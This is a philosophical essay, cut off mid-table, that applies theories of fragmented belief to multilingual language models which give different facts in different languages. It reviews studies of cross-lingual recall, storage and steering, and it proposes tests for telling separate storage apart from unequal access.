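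Lewis sees two legitimate ways to decide what the subject as a whole believes. He himself counts something as true according to the whole system if it is true according to at least one fragment. A stricter standard counts only what is true according to every fragment. On the first standard, the bridge model believes that the bridge opened in 1894 and also believes that it didn't. On the second, it believes neither. On both, it does not believe the contradiction "the bridge did and did not open in 1894", because no fragment contains it. A subject with conflicting fragments can therefore still reason sensibly, since ordinary logic is safe within one fragment and only combining premises from different fragments would cause trouble.

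A set of sets still leaves something out. Imagine a mirror model that says 1912 in German and 1894 in Hindi. It has the same two maps as the bridge model, so $D$ is the same for both, although they behave in opposite ways. Egan therefore pairs each map with the circumstances in which the subject uses it:

$$D = \{\langle B_1, c_1\rangle, \langle B_2, c_2\rangle\}$$

For the bridge model, $c_1$ is a question in German and $c_2$ is a question in Hindi. For the mirror model, the two are swapped. Egan warns that a list of circumstances may be too simple. He adapts a case of Stalnaker's in which Ron plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. Ron's play and his advice draw on different beliefs at the same moment, so $c$ has to specify the kind of behaviour as well as the situation.

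Elga and Rayo's access tables put this into a practical form. Each row pairs an elicitation condition with the information, true or false, that is available to the subject in that condition. Their first example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows her, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name. His table has one row for going from names to apartments, which contains the information, and one for going from apartments to names, which doesn't.

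A table of this kind makes predictions once we add what the subject wants. Elga and Rayo prefer to put a credence function in each row, which assigns a probability to every way things might be. In condition $c$, the subject should choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility according to the credences in that row:

$$\text{EU}_c(a) = \sum_w C_c(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Here $C_c(w)$ is the subject's credence in world $w$ under condition $c$, and $U(a,w)$ is how much the subject values the result of doing $a$ in that world.

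An access table doesn't specify how a subject stores information, or even whether the subject stored it before being asked. Elga and Rayo borrow the example of a bookshop whose customers only want their books quickly and don't care whether the shop keeps them in a warehouse or prints them to order. Access tables are therefore convenient for language models, since we can fill them in from answers alone.

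### The bridge model's table

This table covers all five conditions of the bridge case in three rows:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| A question in German | The bridge opened in 1894 |
| A question in Hindi | The bridge opened in 1912 |
| A question in Hindi, after an instruction to recall the German article | The bridge opened in 1894 |

The table is shorter than the list of answers because it treats yes/no questions and open questions alike. Elga and Rayo want elicitation conditions to be fine enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. A table with a separate row for every wording of every question would be too fine, because it would only list the model's answers.

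The table leaves out the scatter, so it explains the model's usual answers better than its exceptions. Using the share of answers that favour 1894 as the credence in each row would not fix this. Those shares are about 0.95 for German, 0.15 for Hindi and 0.7 for Hindi with the instruction. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then with a credence of 0.7 "yes" has an expected utility of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3. A subject that follows the rule for choosing actions would therefore say yes every time, not seven times out of ten. The random draw that picks each word may explain the other three answers, or there may be some finer condition that nobody has identified.

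It also has no row for a prompt that mixes the two languages, and the prediction depends on what exactly selects the row. It could be the language of the question or the language in which the model writes its answer. In the bridge case these always coincide, but a tester can separate them:

| Prompt | If the question's language selects the row | If the answer's language selects the row |
|---|---|---|
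| Question in German, answer in Hindi | 1894 | 1912 |
| Question in Hindi, answer in German | 1912 | 1894 |

If the language of the answer determines which date a model recalls, a model that has to give the date in both languages within one reply might write 1894 in the German sentence and 1912 in the Hindi one, much as Ron plays well and advises badly at the same time. The experiment by Diskind and colleagues gives some reason to expect the answer's language to matter, since models recalled more when they answered in a language of their choice and then translated back. But the instructions also made the models reason about where a fact comes from, which may explain some of the improvement.

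Once the model has written 1894 in a conversation, it can copy that date in any language, so a reply that gives the same date twice is weak evidence that the model has a single view. Two different dates in a reply are much better evidence of a division, because the model could still read the first date when it gave the second.

On the fragmented account, each answer to a mixed-language prompt should come from one map or the other, whatever selects the row. If mixing the languages made the model say 1903, about halfway between the two dates, neither map would explain the answer.

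Dividing beliefs by language seems like a defect, since a bridge has the same date in every language. Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, defends divided minds on the grounds that different tasks call for different ideas, even on the same topic. That doesn't apply to the bridge model, whose task in both languages is to give the date. Egan's defence fits better. He argues that a subject with unreliable ways of forming beliefs may benefit from keeping the bad beliefs apart, because they then misdirect less of its behaviour. If 1912 came from a poor source, a fragmented model gets the date wrong in Hindi, while a unified model with the same error would get it wrong in every language. A unified model with the date from the German article would be better than either.

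### Whether the answers in each language fit together

A fragment is an internally consistent body of belief, so one wrong date is not enough to make one. Lewis had two maps of Princeton because his beliefs about the street, the railway and the route between them formed a usable picture in each situation. If the bridge model has a Hindi fragment in which the bridge opened in 1912, its other Hindi answers should fit that date.

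A tester could check this with questions that don't mention either date, each in a new conversation so that the model can't copy from an earlier answer:

| Question, in Hindi | Answer that fits 1894 | Answer that fits 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| How many years had the bridge been open in 1950? | 56 | 38 |
| Was it open when the Wright brothers first flew, in 1903? | Yes | No |
| Could an engineer who died in 1905 have attended the opening? | Yes | No |

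The tester should also ask who built the bridge. If the model names an engineer in one Hindi conversation and says in another that he died in 1905, it shouldn't describe him cutting the ribbon at the bridge's opening.

If the Hindi answers come from the right-hand column, then 1912 works in Hindi as a belief would, and the case for a Hindi fragment is good. If they come from the middle column, the correct date is guiding the Hindi answers, and "1912" is a quirk of how the model responds when asked for the date directly. If the answers follow no pattern, the model has no settled picture in Hindi, and we have no reason to credit it with a second fragment.

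On the possible-worlds model, a fragment contains every consequence of its contents, however remote, which is too much coherence to require. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports a similar objection. Someone may see that one formula implies a second and that the second implies a third, without seeing that the first implies the third. But if her credences in that situation are coherent, they already respect that last implication, so the theory wrongly predicts that she can recognise it. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz considers fragments more promising than impossible worlds but still "a crude simplification", because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight.

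Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, partly meet this worry by requiring coherence only locally, so that obvious logical consequences become available as the subject's attention shifts. A similar standard for the bridge would count only consequences that the model can draw when given the date. The tester would say in Hindi that some other bridge opened in 1912 and ask how long it had been open in 1950. If the model can't answer 38 even then, its failure on the real bridge isn't evidence of fragmentation. This control is needed because a system can fail to combine two pieces of information without having divided beliefs. Stalnaker describes a machine with one part that registers whether a first number is odd or even and another part that does the same for a second number. Without a third part to connect them, it can't report whether the sum is odd or even. *Fragmentation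 and Representation Processing* attributes such limits to how a system processes information and argues that they needn't involve fragments.

There seems to be no published test of whether a model's answers in one language form a coherent picture that conflicts with its picture in another. The benchmarks discussed earlier score each answer separately, so a wrong answer in Hindi counts as wrong whether or not it fits the model's other Hindi answers. In existing tests of mathematics, recent models reason almost equally well in different languages. This makes it somewhat more likely that a model could work out what 1912 implies, but doesn't show that it would.

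The closest indirect evidence suggests that at least one model, Llama 3.1 8B, has a missing map in Korean rather than a second one. Of the Korean statements in the SWORD test, it accepted 88.4% of the true ones and 70.6% of the plausible falsehoods. These rates add up to 159%, so it accepted both the true statement and the false one for at least 59% of the facts. In English, it did so for at most about 24%. Some of these pairs are compatible (two people can have the same birthplace), but others aren't, and a subject with a settled picture in Korean would not accept both statements so often.

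### Norby's objection

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* (2014) that fragments explain nothing. In his version of Lewis's example, a man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that they are parallel. Sometimes he gives directions that fit the first two beliefs, and sometimes directions that fit the third. A defender of fragments explains this with a law that whenever the fragment containing a belief is active, you are disposed to act as if the belief is true.

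Norby asks what "active" means here. If an active fragment is one that is guiding behaviour now, the law is trivial, because it amounts to saying that people are disposed to act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it. The alternative is to name the conditions that make a belief active. Psychologists know some of these for human memory, such as how recently and how often someone has recalled something, and whether a cue is present. For example, you may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives you the letters "Sal". But once we know the conditions, we can predict the behaviour from them alone, and we no longer need fragments.

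He also doubts that fragments correspond to real divisions in the mind. Suppose someone's beliefs about octopuses conflict with her beliefs about spiders. A picture of an octopus can bring the octopus beliefs to mind and leave the spider beliefs dormant, even if the same memory system holds both.

For the bridge model, we have a good answer to the charge of triviality. A simple program can tell that a prompt is in Hindi before we see the model's answer. So the claim that Hindi prompts bring out the answer 1912 isn't true by definition, and further Hindi conversations could refute it. We can't test Magellan's case this way, because Norby never says which situations bring out which directions.

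But this reply leads to the other half of the dilemma. If the language of the prompt predicts the answer, we may not need to mention fragments. We could just say that the model usually answers 1912 when someone asks for the date in Hindi. The best response is that this rule covers one question, while the hypothesis of a Hindi fragment covers many. For example, the rule doesn't predict how the model will answer if someone asks how long the bridge had been open in 1950. The hypothesis predicts, before anyone has asked, that the model will say 38 years in Hindi and 56 in German. If such predictions succeed, the fragment helps explain the answers in a way that the language of the prompt alone doesn't. The reply to Norby therefore depends on whether the model's answers are coherent within each language.

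Norby could answer that a single remembered date explains the whole pattern. The Hindi wording brings up 1912, and the model works out its other answers from that date by ordinary arithmetic. To show that a larger body of belief is involved, we would need several facts that don't follow from one another to change together. Suppose the model also names a different builder in each language. If a larger body of belief is involved, the instruction to recall the German article should change the builder as well as changing the date to 1894. If the date and the builder each changed independently in 70% of replies, then 42% of replies (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) would combine the date from one language with the builder from the other. Many such mixed replies would support Norby. A low rate would support fragmentation, though less strongly, because a model tends to make the second half of a reply fit the first.

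The limited published results on hints favour Norby. When Goldman and colleagues named the source language and then added the title of the Wikipedia article, Gemini 2.0 Flash recalled more at each step. Memory improves with better cues in the same way, and the language of the question did not change. A theory of cues may be enough to explain the common case in which a model knows a fact in one language but fails to produce it in another. Fragments are more useful for explaining cases where the model has a definite and different answer in the second language.

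### Belief or mere acceptance

Norby has a further argument, which applies even if we stop looking for a precise law. A defender of fragments can still say that someone who believes something will, in some circumstances, act as if it is true, but this also holds for states that aren't beliefs. Stalnaker calls the broader category acceptance, and *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* quotes his definition: to accept a proposition is to "treat it as true for some reason". Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were to keep the conversation moving. I accept that the tooth is gold without believing it. On the unified picture, the difference is that a belief guides behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, while my acceptance ends with the conversation. Norby argues that this difference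 disappears if beliefs can also be confined to certain circumstances.

This worry is pressing for language models because they readily go along with what a user assumes. If the Hindi question had been "Why did the bridge open as late as 1912?", the model's reply would be weak evidence of what it believes. But in the bridge case, each question comes in a new conversation and nobody suggests 1912, so the model isn't going along with a user's assumption. A tester could also ask it in Hindi to correct a text that gives the date as 1894, or to choose a year for a memorial plaque. If the model relies on 1912 in all these tasks, its use of that date isn't confined to one conversation or one purpose.

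The range of circumstances is also much wider than in the gold tooth example. Suppose a second model understands only Hindi and answers every Hindi question just as the bridge model does. If its answers fit together, we would say that it believes, in the thin sense, that the bridge opened in 1912. It would be odd to say that the bridge model merely accepts this in Hindi because it can also speak German. So Norby is right that "acts as if it is true in some circumstances" is too weak a test for belief, but a condition as broad as a whole language can support a stronger test.

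Defenders of fragments disagree about whether they need to say more in reply to Norby. Elga and Rayo judge an access table by how well it systematises behaviour and leave the mechanism open. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, tie fragments to how a mind stores information. On their view, if the bridge model stored the German date and the Hindi date separately, its fragments would be more than a pattern in its answers.

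## Separate storage or unequal access

Lewis left open whether a body of belief is divided by how people store information or by how they use it. The same question leads to two hypotheses about the bridge model. According to separate storage, the model encodes a fact separately for each language, so 1894 can be stored for German but missing for Hindi. According to unequal access, the model encodes the fact once but can use it more easily in some languages than in others. Both hypotheses fit the answers in the bridge table, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

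### Fragments as parts of a mind

Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that fragments are real parts of the mind, data structures that a person can access independently of one another. A belief and its negation can coexist in different fragments, but if they end up in the same fragment, the person starts revising one of them. New information usually changes only the fragment in use at the time, and one belief can have copies in several fragments, so beliefs with many copies are the hardest to change. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use this to explain why people would give up a law of arithmetic on expert advice sooner than they would give up the belief that they are good people.

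The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued for something similar in the 1980s. He thought human memory was too large for anyone to search all of it whenever a question comes up. People search one compartment at a time, so they sometimes fail to combine beliefs from different compartments.

The architectural view, unlike an access table, is a claim about what is in the head, so Bendaña and Mandelbaum look to psychology for support. They predict that changing something irrelevant to a task can change what a person recalls. They also cite experiments in which people use conflicting information. In one, by Johnson and Seifert in 1994, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They read in one message that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room, and in the next that this was wrong. When later asked about the fire, 90% of those who had read the correction still mentioned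 these materials, although more than 90% remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the two messages were stored in different fragments and that the type of question determined which fragment a participant accessed.

The bridge model behaves as Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict, because its answer changes with the language of the question, which is irrelevant to the year the bridge opened. They also speculate that people find the right fragment by searching headings before contents. A fragment's heading is at first usually the place where the person learned its contents. On this account, someone who learned the word "pusillanimous" in a café will recall it faster after a reminder of the café. In a language model, the language of the training text could work as a heading, though Bendaña and Mandelbaum write only about people.

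Fragments differ from mental files. Philosophers usually think of a mental file as a store of information about one thing, such as a person or a city. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* notes that Cherniak and Egan sometimes describe fragments as files, but argues that the two do different, complementary jobs. On this distinction, Pierre has two files on one city but may have only one fragment. A German fragment would contain files on many bridges and engineers. The same chapter argues that both notions risk either explaining very little or conflicting with the evidence.

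In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum come close to dismissing the choice between storage and access. They see no important difference between having two databases but opening only one at a time, and having one database but reaching only half of it. They add that they have no idea how to find out whether someone's difficulty comes from a bad search or bad organisation. This should be easier to find out for language models, because researchers can train a model from scratch on texts they have written and record its internal activity while it answers.

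### How a multilingual model recalls a fact

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every piece of text so far, modifies these lists and passes them on, and the model predicts the next word from the output of the last layer. Studies of these internal states suggest that a multilingual model recalls a fact in three stages:

1. The early layers turn the question into a representation that is largely the same whatever the language.
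2. The middle layers use this representation to retrieve the answer.
3. The last layers put the answer into the language of the reply.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, combined earlier findings into this pipeline and examined it in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They tested 477 facts, each in six languages, using unfinished sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is". They applied the logit lens, which turns the internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. When the model completed a Japanese sentence correctly, the English word for the answer had on average risen to first place by layer 21, and the Japanese word overtook it only in the last few layers.

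The model got 78.7% of the examples wrong. In 21.7% of these failures, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model didn't convert it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never became the top-ranked answer. This second group probably includes many facts the model doesn't have, so its size doesn't measure how often retrieval fails.

The two hypotheses place the bridge model's failure at different points. On unequal access, there is one entry for the date, and the Hindi question either fails to retrieve it at the second stage or loses it at the third. The third stage is an unlikely culprit, because a year in digits needs hardly any translation. On separate storage, the trouble starts at the first stage. The Hindi question never becomes a fully shared representation, and the middle layers retrieve whatever training attached to the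 Hindi version. (A failure to link the bridge's two names would also occur at the first stage, but that is Pierre's problem.)

### Models that keep their languages apart

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced something like separate storage. They trained many small models, typically with about two million weights, on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The facts were written in two artificial languages that shared only names, cities and years, so the names were always linked across languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models were more than 99% accurate on new wordings in the language of training, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

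Blum and colleagues then compared the models' internal states just before the answer. Models that later transferred facts badly went through an early phase of training in which the language of a sentence affected these states more than its meaning did. To measure this, they defined a language unification score:

$$\text{unification} = \text{average over facts of } \frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}$$

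Here $X$ contains the model's representations of a fact in one language, and $Y$ contains those for the same fact in the other. sim is their average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A score near 1 means that changing the language affects the representation about as little as rewording the fact within one language.

Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. A second version, which compares gradients (the changes each sentence would make to the weights during training), had a correlation of 0.94. This version is more directly relevant to storage, because sentences with similar gradients rely on similar weights. But both correlations partly reflect a common cause, because models that saw more facts in both languages had higher scores and also transferred better.

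Blum and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment on the causes of separation. They proposed that a model separates its languages when language is informative and extractable. Language is informative if it helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. It is extractable if the model can easily recognise it. When both conditions hold, the model learns to sort sentences by language before it learns the facts. To test the first condition, they added the same new facts to the training data in two ways, one that evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages and one that exaggerated the differences. Neither increased the number of facts that appeared in both languages. Models transferred facts between languages worst when the differences were exaggerated. To test the second condition, they made the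 models read single characters instead of whole words, which makes a language harder to recognise, and they report that the results supported their hypothesis.

This would help explain why models transfer facts less well between languages with different scripts, since a script identifies a language almost immediately. But it doesn't show that large commercial models store facts separately, because they have far more capacity and are trained on each fact in more varied contexts. Separation also may not affect all facts equally. One of the small models transferred every year correctly but not every city.

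The models in this experiment learned a fact in one language, and nothing in the training data gave a different answer in the other. Their wrong answers are therefore better described as guesses that fill a gap than as competing beliefs.

### Facts that a model has but doesn't produce

Lu and colleagues found signs that Llama's difficulty with languages other than English often came from trouble accessing stored facts. At layer 16, just before the model began to retrieve the answer, the word for the relation in question (such as "religion") ranked first in 43.3% of cases for English prompts and 32.7% for prompts in other languages. The same process seemed to run in the other languages, but more weakly.

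They strengthened it by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state. They built the vector by averaging the model's internal states, over all relations and languages, on prompts that began with five worked examples. Adding it to a prompt without examples made the model retrieve more correct answers. A second vector, the average difference between a translation prompt and a recall prompt, helped at the third stage, raising the share of correct English answers that the model converted to the target language from 39.6% to 67.7%. Using both vectors raised accuracy by 19.0 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

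These vectors are averages over hundreds of prompts, so they can't supply a specific fact such as Thailand's main religion. That information must have been in the weights. This is good evidence for unequal access in this model. But the facts were about things like currencies, religions and famous musicians, which texts in many languages mention, so the result doesn't show how the model stores a fact that appeared in only one language in its training data.

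Diskind and colleagues tested such facts in larger models. Their method, which lets the model choose a language, gained 15 points on ECLeKTic, compared with 9 for going through English every time. It also scored slightly higher than telling the model the language of the Wikipedia article (53.1% against 51.0%). On facts that Wikipedia covers in all of the tested languages, the method gained 16 points, compared with 7 for reasoning in the language of the question. A model may therefore have trouble using a fact in Hindi even if it has read the fact in Hindi.

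These results also suggest that asking in English isn't always the best way to get a fact from a model. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, found the same with multiple-choice questions about Chinese, Korean and Arab topics. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 71.7% of the Chinese questions correctly in Chinese and 61.2% in English translation. Telling it to think in Chinese and answer in English raised the English score to 64.4%, although most of its replies were still in Chinese.

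Diskind and colleagues describe their method as unlocking knowledge that the model already has. That seems right, but it doesn't count against separate storage. If the model stores 1894 separately for German, switching to German in the middle of a Hindi conversation would give it access to that knowledge, so both hypotheses predict the improvement. Reasoning in the language of the question is a better test because it involves no switch, and it produced less than half the improvement.

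### Missing facts and unrecalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer a way to distinguish a fact that a model lacks from one that it fails to recall. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions or tasks for each. Thirteen models did each one eight times. Two of the tasks give the model the original article text up to the missing word, and ask it either to continue or to answer a question. Four ordinary questions ask about the fact without this text, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). With $g(q)$ for the share of correct answers to $q$, the definitions are:

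$$\text{the model encodes } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f$$

$$\text{the model knows } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

$E_f$ contains the two tasks with the article text, and $Q_f$ contains the four ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. In models built to reason, reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Obscure facts were also harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded.

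Calderon and colleagues didn't compare languages, and their definition counts a fact as encoded even if the model can never recall it when asked in Hindi. But a tester could adapt their method to the bridge by giving the model the German article up to the date and then, in a new conversation, a Hindi translation that also stops before the date. If the model correctly completes both texts with 1894 but still says 1912 when asked plainly in Hindi, it can retrieve the date from Hindi given enough context, which supports unequal access. If it completes only the German text correctly, separate storage becomes more likely, though a very weak route from Hindi to a single entry would produce the same result. And if it completes the Hindi text with 1912, it may have learned that date from another source.

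The article text could also help the model guess, for instance by mentioning when construction began. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that the preceding text makes easy to guess, and anyone adapting the test would need to do the same.

### Steering answers from one language towards another

The interventions by Lu and colleagues are a form of inference-time steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. Manev (2026) used steering in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* to test whether a model answering in English can give the answers it would give in another language.

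He first measured how much the answers of four models (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick) vary between English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. The questions asked for things like a country's capital or a person's religion, occupation or citizenship. Each model answered each question ten times at each of two levels of randomness, and another model, GPT-5.1, helped convert the answers into a standard English form. This gives a distribution of answers for each language. Manev compared distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is:

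$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}$$

The distance is 0 if the model gives each answer equally often in both languages, and 1 if the two languages have no answers in common. It is about 0.87 for the bridge model's answers to "When did the bridge open?" in German and Hindi, assuming that none of the stray answers match.

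Manev's averages were much lower, ranging from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. Capitals varied least (0.125) and occupations most (0.405). Some of the distance is due to chance, since a model that chose evenly between two answers in both languages would have an expected distance of about 0.15. Manev argues that noise isn't the main explanation because the pattern was the same at both levels of randomness, and chance alone wouldn't make occupations vary so much more than capitals.

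A more serious limitation for studying belief is that Manev chose many of the questions because they have several correct answers. The chess player Boris Spassky, for example, had more than one citizenship, so a model that names different countries in English and Spanish isn't necessarily contradicting itself.

Manev steered only Gemma 3 12B, aiming to make its English answers more like its German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. He paired answers the model preferred in English with answers it preferred in the other language, and recorded the model's internal state with each answer. He then averaged the differences between the paired states and added the resulting vector to the model's internal state when it answered new English questions. He compared steering with a simple instruction to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country concerned. The table shows the distance between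 the English answers and those in the other language, excluding pairs with identical answers.

| Other language | No intervention | Instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 |
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 |

Steering reduced the distance by 17% for German, 14% for Bulgarian and 6% for Spanish, though the Spanish reduction wasn't statistically significant. The instruction reduced it more in all three languages. A third method, training a small add-on to the model to prefer the other language's answers, also reduced the distances, but less than the instruction.

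Steering could also make answers worse. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, one Bulgarian vector worsened the answers for 182 subjects and improved them for only 36. The effect of steering also didn't spread much beyond the facts in question. Manev wrote everyday scenarios with one choice typical of English-speaking countries and one typical of the other country, such as an early or a late dinner. The instruction raised the share of choices typical of the other country from 32.7% to 86.0%, while steering raised it only to 33.3%.

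Manev concludes that the inconsistency is at least partly a problem of selection, in which the model has the other language's answers available but doesn't choose them in English. The test questions were about subjects that hadn't contributed to the vectors, so the vectors couldn't simply have supplied the answers. But choosing a different citizenship for Spassky differs from recovering a date that the model denies, because two true answers can be stored in one place without conflict. Most of the distance also remained after steering, so selection may explain only part of it.

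### What a successful cue shows

In the bridge case, the model's German answers show without a cue that it has stored the date. It says 1894 in nine out of ten answers to the open German question, and its weights are its only source for the date. A cue could show that the model can retrieve the stored date in a Hindi conversation, but the tester has to make sure that the cue didn't provide the answer.

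Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined this problem by giving sixteen open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It also helped every model in all seven languages of a multilingual test. For example, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B in Arabic from 28.4% to 43.6%.

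But a cue also gives information. Sok and colleagues point out that someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. The problem is worse when the answer is a year. If the first token is "189", only ten years are possible, so a blind guess is right a tenth of the time.

To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer. They cued each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities. Both cues often changed the model's answer, at about the same rate. But four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, when 50% would be expected if the cue only supplied information. This suggests that the models sometimes recognised a correct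 answer they hadn't produced. It doesn't show this for any single question, so Sok and colleagues don't treat a corrected answer as proof that the model had encoded the fact.

The same caution applies to the bridge model's seven yes answers in Hindi after it was told to recall the German article. The instruction doesn't contain the date, but the question does, and mentioning an article might make the model more likely to answer yes to any year. The tester should also give the same instruction and ask whether the bridge opened in 1887. If the model answers no to 1887 and yes to 1894, the instruction has helped it use the stored date. An open question after the instruction would be a better test.

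Passing this test would show that the model can retrieve the date in the Hindi conversation with help, but not how it stores the date, because the instruction mentions German and could lead the model to a German store. A vector that improves recall in general, like the first one that Lu and colleagues used, is less likely to do this, but that vector came partly from English prompts and strengthened a process that runs close to English. If a cue or steering recovers the fact, that is good evidence that the model isn't simply ignorant of it, and much weaker evidence that the model has a single entry for it.

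### One belief or two

It would be natural to think that separate storage means two beliefs and unequal access means one. But the number of beliefs also depends on where the answer 1912 comes from:

| What the model has stored | Where the Hindi answer comes from | Stored beliefs about the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 for German, 1912 for Hindi | The Hindi entry | Two |
| 1894 for German, nothing for Hindi | A guess | One |
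| 1894 once, for all languages | A guess after retrieval fails | One |
| 1894 and 1912 together, with the language selecting one | The entry for 1912 | Two |

The first row is the clearest case of fragmentation as Bendaña and Mandelbaum understand it. The second row is also separate storage, and it is what Blum and colleagues produced in their small models. In this case, though, the model has only one belief about the date, because the Hindi store has none.

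The last row is harder to classify. Bendaña and Mandelbaum distinguish databases partly by what a subject can access together. If the model can retrieve only 1894 when asked in German and only 1912 when asked in Hindi, it has two fragments by that standard, even if the same weights hold both dates. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum also hold that contradictory beliefs in one fragment trigger a revision, and a model whose weights stay fixed between conversations never makes one, so the two dates might not be beliefs in their sense.

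The architectural and behavioural views differ on the two rows with guesses. A guess can be stable. If most of the bridges that Hindi texts mention opened around 1912, the model might keep giving that year without having stored it for this bridge. It might also correctly infer from that year that the bridge had been open for 38 years in 1950. Elga and Rayo would still enter 1912 in the Hindi row of the access table, which leaves the question of storage open. In the thin sense of belief, the model would also believe, when answering in Hindi, that the bridge opened in 1912. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take beliefs to be stored representations, so they would not count this as a second belief.

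So finding either a single entry for 1894 or separate stores wouldn't settle whether the model has two beliefs in the thin sense. Separate stores would make the answers independent, so the model could learn a new date in German and keep its old answer in Hindi. Researchers can test for this independence directly by changing a fact in one language.

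## When a fact is learned or changed in one language

Suppose someone trains the bridge model further on a German article that mentions a repair in 1931, which no other text reports. The model may or may not then give 1931 when asked in Hindi for the year of the repair. Its response is evidence about whether its beliefs are divided, because a lasting division has to persist when the model learns something new.

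### Why fragments can't all learn everything

Egan argues that a fragmented subject can't update every fragment on all the evidence it receives. In his example, a person divided like Lucille, with the name Gretl in one fragment but not the other, watches *The Sound of Music*. If both fragments took in the film, the person could afterwards use the name for any purpose. Usually they can't, and they may still fail to recall it when asked. Fragments that absorb all the same evidence also become more alike, until they hardly differ.

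If learning a fact updated every fragment, it would also be unclear how anyone becomes fragmented. The person learned the name at some point, so every fragment would now have it.

Egan therefore wants the formal description to include what evidence each fragment is sensitive to, as well as its content and the circumstances in which it guides behaviour. In the notation used earlier, each pair becomes a triple:

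$$D = \{\langle B_1, c_1, e_1\rangle, \langle B_2, c_2, e_2\rangle\}$$

If the bridge model's division were complete, $e_1$ would be German text and $e_2$ Hindi text.

Some changes can happen only to a fragmented subject. Egan calls one of them defragmentation, in which a subject notices that its beliefs conflict and tries to resolve the conflict. He thinks that inferring everything from the contradiction is a very bad way to do this, while weighing the evidence for each belief and dropping the weaker one is a pretty good way. But he has no general theory of defragmentation, and the large literature on rational updating offers little help because it assumes a unified subject.

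### What should reach the Hindi answers

Egan writes about people, but we can combine his argument with the hypotheses about storage to make predictions about a language model. If the model stores facts separately for each language and nothing connects the stores, the 1931 repair doesn't affect its Hindi answers. If it has one store and equal access from every language, it gives 1931 as often in Hindi as in German. If it has one store and unequal access, it gives 1931 in Hindi some of the time.

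Partial spread is only weak evidence for unequal access, though, because mostly separate stores would also produce it. Correcting an old fact could distinguish these explanations better than teaching a new one. Suppose another model answers 1894 in both languages, and further training in German changes its German answer to 1895. If there is one entry and the Hindi question fails to reach it, the model has to guess, so its Hindi answers will probably vary. If there is a separate Hindi entry that the training didn't change, the model should keep answering 1894 in Hindi as consistently as before.

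### Taking facts out of the Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, started with a small model (572 million weights) trained on English text and code. They continued its training on up to 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in so that it wouldn't forget what it knew. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, so the model could have learned these facts only from English.

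For each fact, they put the correct answer and four plausible wrong ones into Persian sentences and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of facts for which this was the correct answer, split by whether the model got the fact right in English.

| Persian text in training | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
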